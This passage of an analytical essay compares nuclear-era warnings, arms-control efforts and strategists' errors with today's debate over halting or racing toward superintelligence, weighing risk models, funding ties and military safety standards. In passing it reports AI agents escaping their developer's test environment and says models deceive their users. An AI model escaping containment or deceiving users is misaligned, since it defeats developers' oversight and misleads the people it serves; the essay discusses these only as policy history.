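| Letter of 1939 | Yes, Germany | Nobody proposed an agreement | Build the bomb first | Helped to start the American programme |
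| Scientists' campaign, 1945–47 | Increasingly, the Soviet Union | Only with inspectors inside each country | More and bigger bombs | No international control, and perhaps more support for the build-up |
| Fallout campaign, 1954–63 | Yes | Yes, for tests above ground | Test underground | Ban on tests above ground, while weapons development continued |
| Freeze, from 1980 | Yes | Disputed | A shield against missiles | A missile-defence programme, and earlier arms talks |

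Belief in a rival does not by itself explain which warnings succeeded and which failed. Americans were as sure in 1963 as in 1950 that the Soviet Union was building weapons, but they accepted a test ban treaty, partly because the harm from testing depended less on what the rival did. A country that stopped building bombs while its enemy continued might be at the enemy's mercy, but fallout from its own tests harmed its children whatever the enemy did.

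Limits on nuclear weapons depended heavily on whether each country could check the other's compliance. A government could detect a large atmospheric explosion from outside the other country's borders. Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections for underground tests, and the test ban treaty left those tests out. Forsberg thought each side could monitor a freeze on missiles and aircraft with the means it already had, but opponents told voters that nobody could verify one. International control in 1946 would have required far more trust, since inspectors would have had to look for secret bomb factories in a closed country.

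A technical fix could help or hinder restraint, but in all three cases here people got the kind of safety that limited the weapons programme least. The hydrogen bomb and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) gave frightened people something to support instead of an agreement. Underground testing made the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty easier to reach, because governments could remove the fallout without giving up the tests.

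These four cases, all involving the United States, cannot prove a rule, but they suggest where warnings about AI are most likely to backfire. A warning that superintelligence may kill everyone faces the same obstacles as the scientists' campaign of 1946. Many American officials already believe that China is racing, and a halt to training would be hard to check without inspections. Some people also propose technical answers, such as relying on a more careful laboratory or hoping that AI itself will solve the alignment problem.

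Warnings about AI escaping its developer's control in testing are more like warnings about fallout, because the developer has reason to fear the harm even if its rivals carry on. OpenAI's response in 2026 also resembled the test ban, because cutting off live internet access dealt with the escapes and let the company keep building more powerful models.

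## Which criticisms depend on the conclusion

Critics accused the nuclear strategists of several faults, and recommending restraint avoids only some of them. The table shows whether each of the main criticisms also applies to people who want to halt AI, and to people who want a careful company or country to build it.

| Criticism of the nuclear strategists | Applies to a case for halting AI? | Applies to a case for careful building? |
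|---|---|---|
| They gave reasons to build more weapons | No, but a halt can justify other uses of power | Yes |
| They used invented numbers and untestable scenarios | Yes, if the case relies on them | Yes, if the case relies on them |
| Their sponsors gained from their conclusions | Less, because a halt would cost AI companies money | Yes |
| They were a closed circle of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Their advice increased the danger | Yes, if the warnings backfire | Yes, if the builders speed up a race |

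### Reasons to build

Raskin complained that theories of counterforce made a larger arsenal look useful. MIRI's proposed agreement would forbid training another model as large as DeepSeek-R1, so the same complaint does not apply to it. An official who wanted to build superintelligence could use the agreement's premise that such a system would be enormously powerful, but would have to reject nearly everything else in it.

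The charge does fit Aschenbrenner, who concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence before China. A milder form of it fits Amodei, whose "middle way" is a reason for Anthropic to keep building. Either man may be right, but fearing AI doesn't answer the charge, just as fearing nuclear war would not have answered it for Wohlstetter.

### Invented numbers

Philip Green's objection to Kahn depended little on which side Kahn was on. Green noticed that Kahn's premise that almost anything might happen in a war could equally have supported disarmament. Kahn showed little interest in that possibility. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (Kahn, 1984), the first idea he wanted to remove from the debate "at the outset" was that people must halt the arms race to achieve "the redemption of mankind". He chose an extravagant version of the idea, which made it easier to dismiss.

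Green also objected to the strategists' method when a supporter of disarmament used it. J. David Singer had used deterrence theorists' own reasoning to expose contradictions in their theory. But Green thought that when Singer used the same reasoning to argue for disarmament, he made a better case against reasonable proposals than for them.

Some AI researchers now use similar methods to argue for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The result depends partly on two things nobody can measure: how large an advantage the winner of a race would gain, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

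*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 per cent if the competitors race and 6.7 per cent if they all keep to a two-year pause. These figures assume that AI developed at full speed would pass through its most dangerous period of growth in 18 months. If it would take 36 months, the risk rises to 87 per cent with racing and 26.1 per cent with a pause. The pause looks better in both cases, but doubling the uncertain estimate of how long this period lasts makes the pause almost four times as dangerous. Both calculations use the same assumptions about how hazardous AI is.

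This is still better practice than Kahn's, because readers can see what the model assumes and how the answer changes with those assumptions, whereas Green could find no principle behind Kahn's choice of figures. But a reader who doubts the assumed hazards has no more reason to trust the 6.7 per cent than Green had to trust Kahn's estimates of the dead.

Parts of the case for restraint don't depend on such figures. Researchers can observe that models deceive their users and that nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. But an argument from ignorance can support either conclusion, as it did for Kahn. Someone who doesn't know what a superintelligence would do may want to stop it, or may think the danger too uncertain to justify stopping it.

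### Who pays

Raskin suspected that the Air Force got the theories it paid for. Air & Space Forces Magazine made a similar accusation against the other side in 1959, writing in its introduction to Wohlstetter's paper that some supporters of a small deterrent had a "vested interest" in moving money from the bomber force to less vital missions. Neither accusation helped determine how many bombers would survive an attack.

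AI safety groups have financial ties of their own, and Landau-Taylor lists many of them in Palladium. Holden Karnofsky, who long led Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. By Landau-Taylor's account, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the funding for effective altruist organisations. In 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny was also briefly a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, but he stepped down to avoid a possible conflict of interest.

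The Air Force gained when a study called for more bombers, but an investor in Anthropic would probably lose money if governments halted AI development. Jaan Tallinn's investments therefore poorly explain why the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, campaigns against superintelligence. Financial interest better explains why someone would argue that a careful company should keep building, or support rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

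Ryan (2004), in *The policy sciences and the unmasking turn of mind*, examines what he calls, following the sociologist Karl Mannheim, "unmasking": exposing a speaker's motives instead of asking whether the speaker is right. He thinks some suspicion is necessary, but proposes two tests for it. The person accused should in principle be able to recognise the description of their motives as true, and the description should allow for more than one motive.

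Raskin's account fails the first test in Ellsberg's case, because Ellsberg would have worked at RAND without pay. The claim that AI executives warn of extinction only to sell their products fails the second test in Altman's case, because in 2015 he expected AI to lead to both great companies and the end of the world.

Ryan adds that institutions can get good work from people with mixed motives. A professor may write an article to advance her career, but it still has to survive other scholars' scrutiny. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited a RAND finding about defences against state hackers. RAND's ties to Anthropic and its funders are a good reason for others to check the finding, but do not show that it is wrong.

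### A closed circle

Green worried about fields in which people had to adopt a political position to become experts. Dissenters in such fields would find it harder to be heard, because the public would not regard them as experts.

Belfield thought the AI risk community resembled RAND as Ellsberg remembered it. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and talked about nothing but work at lunch. When he offered an opinion at an early meeting, Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg was delighted to find people who argued so openly. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president. Belfield had heard people in AI risk talk, as Ellsberg did, of forgoing pensions and working for nothing.

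This is one insider's impression. The habits he describes are common among people who think their work is urgent, and they don't show that those people are mistaken. Secrecy was the more serious problem at RAND. The analysts relied on classified forecasts of Soviet missiles that few outsiders could check, and the estimate that discredited those forecasts was also secret. Belfield thought secrecy had helped the myth of the missile gap persist.

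Anyone can read and criticise the main arguments about superintelligence, which is an advantage over RAND in the 1950s. But the labs keep their strongest models and many of their test results private, so outsiders often have to take both warnings and reassurances on trust. A halt might make this worse. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and cite limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. If governments enforced such restrictions, fewer independent scientists could judge whether the danger had passed.

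### The argument from unequal errors

Defenders of restraint often say that halting AI needlessly would be a less serious mistake than building it if the warnings are right, because people would lose some years of progress rather than possibly everything.

Let *q* be the chance that building AI now causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the cost of a delay that turns out to be needless. If a delay would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when

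*qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D*/(*D* + *L*).

If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify waiting. Scher and colleagues can therefore call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable without showing that extinction is likely.

A nuclear planner could use the same formula to justify more missiles. He would let *q* be the chance that the Soviet Union attacks a country with too few weapons, *L* the destruction of that country and *D* the price of missiles it did not need. Under the formula, he should nearly always buy the missiles. The argument from unequal errors therefore does not in itself favour restraint. A politician who thinks that a Chinese lead in AI would be the worst possible outcome can use the same argument to justify a race.

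The planner's mistake was to set *D* too low. At a 1976 hearing of the U.S. Congress, a speaker complained that the country had spent heavily on closing gaps that were "non-existent" or "insignificant". Needless missiles also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own. Likewise, a supporter of restraint has to count all the losses from a needless delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to count it. He helped devise the model of a race between AI teams described earlier, but here he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and that success would give them 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of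 killing everyone increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent. The formula also gives the same answer for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97 per cent of people die, and few people would accept the second. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and notes that someone who also counts future generations could favour a very long delay if it made extinction less likely.

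The choice is also rarely between building superintelligence now and never building it. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of the world's population. Even if a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, provided the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Bostrom himself calculates that waiting is best under many combinations of risk and safety progress, though usually for less than ten years. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, still calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

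These calculations assume that people use the delay to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which researchers learn nothing. If computing power stays the same, the pause only prolongs people's exposure to a dangerous level of AI. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory moves through the later levels faster when it restarts, and in one example the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points. But the paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, that computing power left unused during an agreement could cause a dangerously fast advance when the agreement ends. Whether an idle pause helps therefore depends on whether the danger comes mainly from long exposure at each level or from moving through the levels too fast.

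Landau-Taylor also doubts that people would use the extra time well. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years might leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. His view of American decline is as hard to test as the forecasts he criticises, but he is right that supporters of delay should say what would improve in the meantime.

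### What restraint can justify

A theory that gives officials no reason to build AI may still give them reasons to watch people, centralise power or use force. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. Under their proposal, governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, inspect AI chips, and disrupt rogue projects.

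Landau-Taylor objects that the inspectors' powers would keep growing as methods improved. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes strong controls and a national security exemption that moves AI from companies to the military.

Scher and colleagues reply that narrow powers and shared international control would make abuse less likely, and that a race could concentrate power far more. This is a good reply to anyone who believes superintelligence is near, but someone who doubts this would see only the new powers. Deterrence by sabotage involves force more directly because it relies on states being willing to attack each other's data centres.

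The AI Futures Project has tried to answer the worry about concentrated power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, make the labs disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it could make an agreement harder to keep. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster rose sharply with the number of teams.

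People who urge a halt can fairly say that they don't justify building AI, but they still have to defend the halt, as nuclear strategists had to defend the weapons.

### Khlaaf and West on military safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of existential risk and an AI arms race has already lowered safety standards in defence. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk but not decide how much of it society should accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on risks people already accepted in daily life.

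No democratic body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, and describe these groups' changes to the meaning of engineers' terms as "safety revisionism". A traditional safety case shows that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The labs' versions often concern what a general-purpose model might do anywhere, and use words such as "catastrophe" without giving an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and West compare this to certifying an aircraft without specifying what kind it is.

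They think the change helps unreliable AI get into military use, because an official who sees the familiar words may believe that a system has passed the familiar tests. Fear of falling behind China then makes those tests look like a harmful delay. They point to the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI and led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Israel's use of AI models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, even though such models handled Arabic poorly. The AI Now Institute, which published the report, says this makes untested and unreliable systems seem normal.

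Khlaaf and West show that the labs use "safety case" differently from other engineers. They have much weaker evidence that fear of extinction led armed forces to lower their standards. They quote Vice President JD Vance saying that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", but he was dismissing people who worried about AI. Hegseth's 2026 memo blamed the pace of commercial innovation. Anthropic lost its government business partly because it would not let an unreliable model control lethal weapons.

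Their criticism of arms-race talk is stronger, and it does apply to some people who fear AI. The articles they cite as examples include one co-written by Amodei and another by Hendrycks and Schmidt. The criticism does not apply to MIRI, which points to the nuclear industry's strict precautions as an example to follow.

Other people concerned about AI safety also reject the idea that competition excuses poor engineering. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argues that unreliable and dangerous AI has no value even when countries are competing. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends borrowing from the rules for aircraft and medicines, and suggests that doing so could bring together safety engineers and people worried about extinction.

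Events since 2025 have weakened Khlaaf and West's complaint that the dangers are speculative. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, which gave engineers an actual failure to study. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run also worked somewhat like a traditional one, since the company stopped when one of its assumptions proved false. But OpenAI both wrote the safety case and decided how much risk to accept, a decision Starr thought belonged to the public.

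### Who answers for a warning that backfires

If warnings about superintelligence did bring it closer, how much we should blame the people who gave them depends on whether they could have foreseen that effect, whether they gained from it, and whether they changed course.

If Landau-Taylor accurately remembers his conversations in 2013, two leaders of the movement already knew that their campaign might backfire, so they could not claim to have been surprised. But keeping quiet was risky too, because companies might have built the same technology with nobody working on its dangers. If the leaders were at fault, it was for failing to compare the two risks carefully. The problem was easier to foresee by 2021, when Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, because DeepMind and OpenAI had already become rivals.

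People who gain from a mistake are more to blame for it, since they had a reason to overlook it. Founders and investors gained shares in some of the world's most valuable companies, while someone who only published an argument gained mostly attention and donations. Founders also made their own decisions. Altman chose to start a laboratory after reading the warnings, so he is more responsible for OpenAI than Yudkowsky is.

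When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, he resigned from the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, though others had joined because they feared a German bomb. In the AI case, Tallinn came to doubt the work of the laboratories he had funded, and Landau-Taylor dates other leaders' public criticism of the labs to 2022. But Landau-Taylor complains that they have kept nearly the same strategy and merely turned from entrepreneurs to governments. If governments respond by racing, it will be much harder to call that unforeseeable.

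A warning may do great harm and still be true. Einstein's letter helped to start the American bomb programme, and he was right that a single bomb could destroy a port. The history of OpenAI's founding cannot settle whether people could control a superintelligence, because that depends on how the system would behave. Landau-Taylor, who compares the "doomers" to earlier apocalyptic movements, concedes that such patterns do not show whether a particular prediction is true.

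Good intentions also don't determine a warning's effects. Ellsberg and his colleagues sincerely wanted to prevent a nuclear war, but they spent years on a missile gap that did not exist. Ellsberg later wrote that "unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe."
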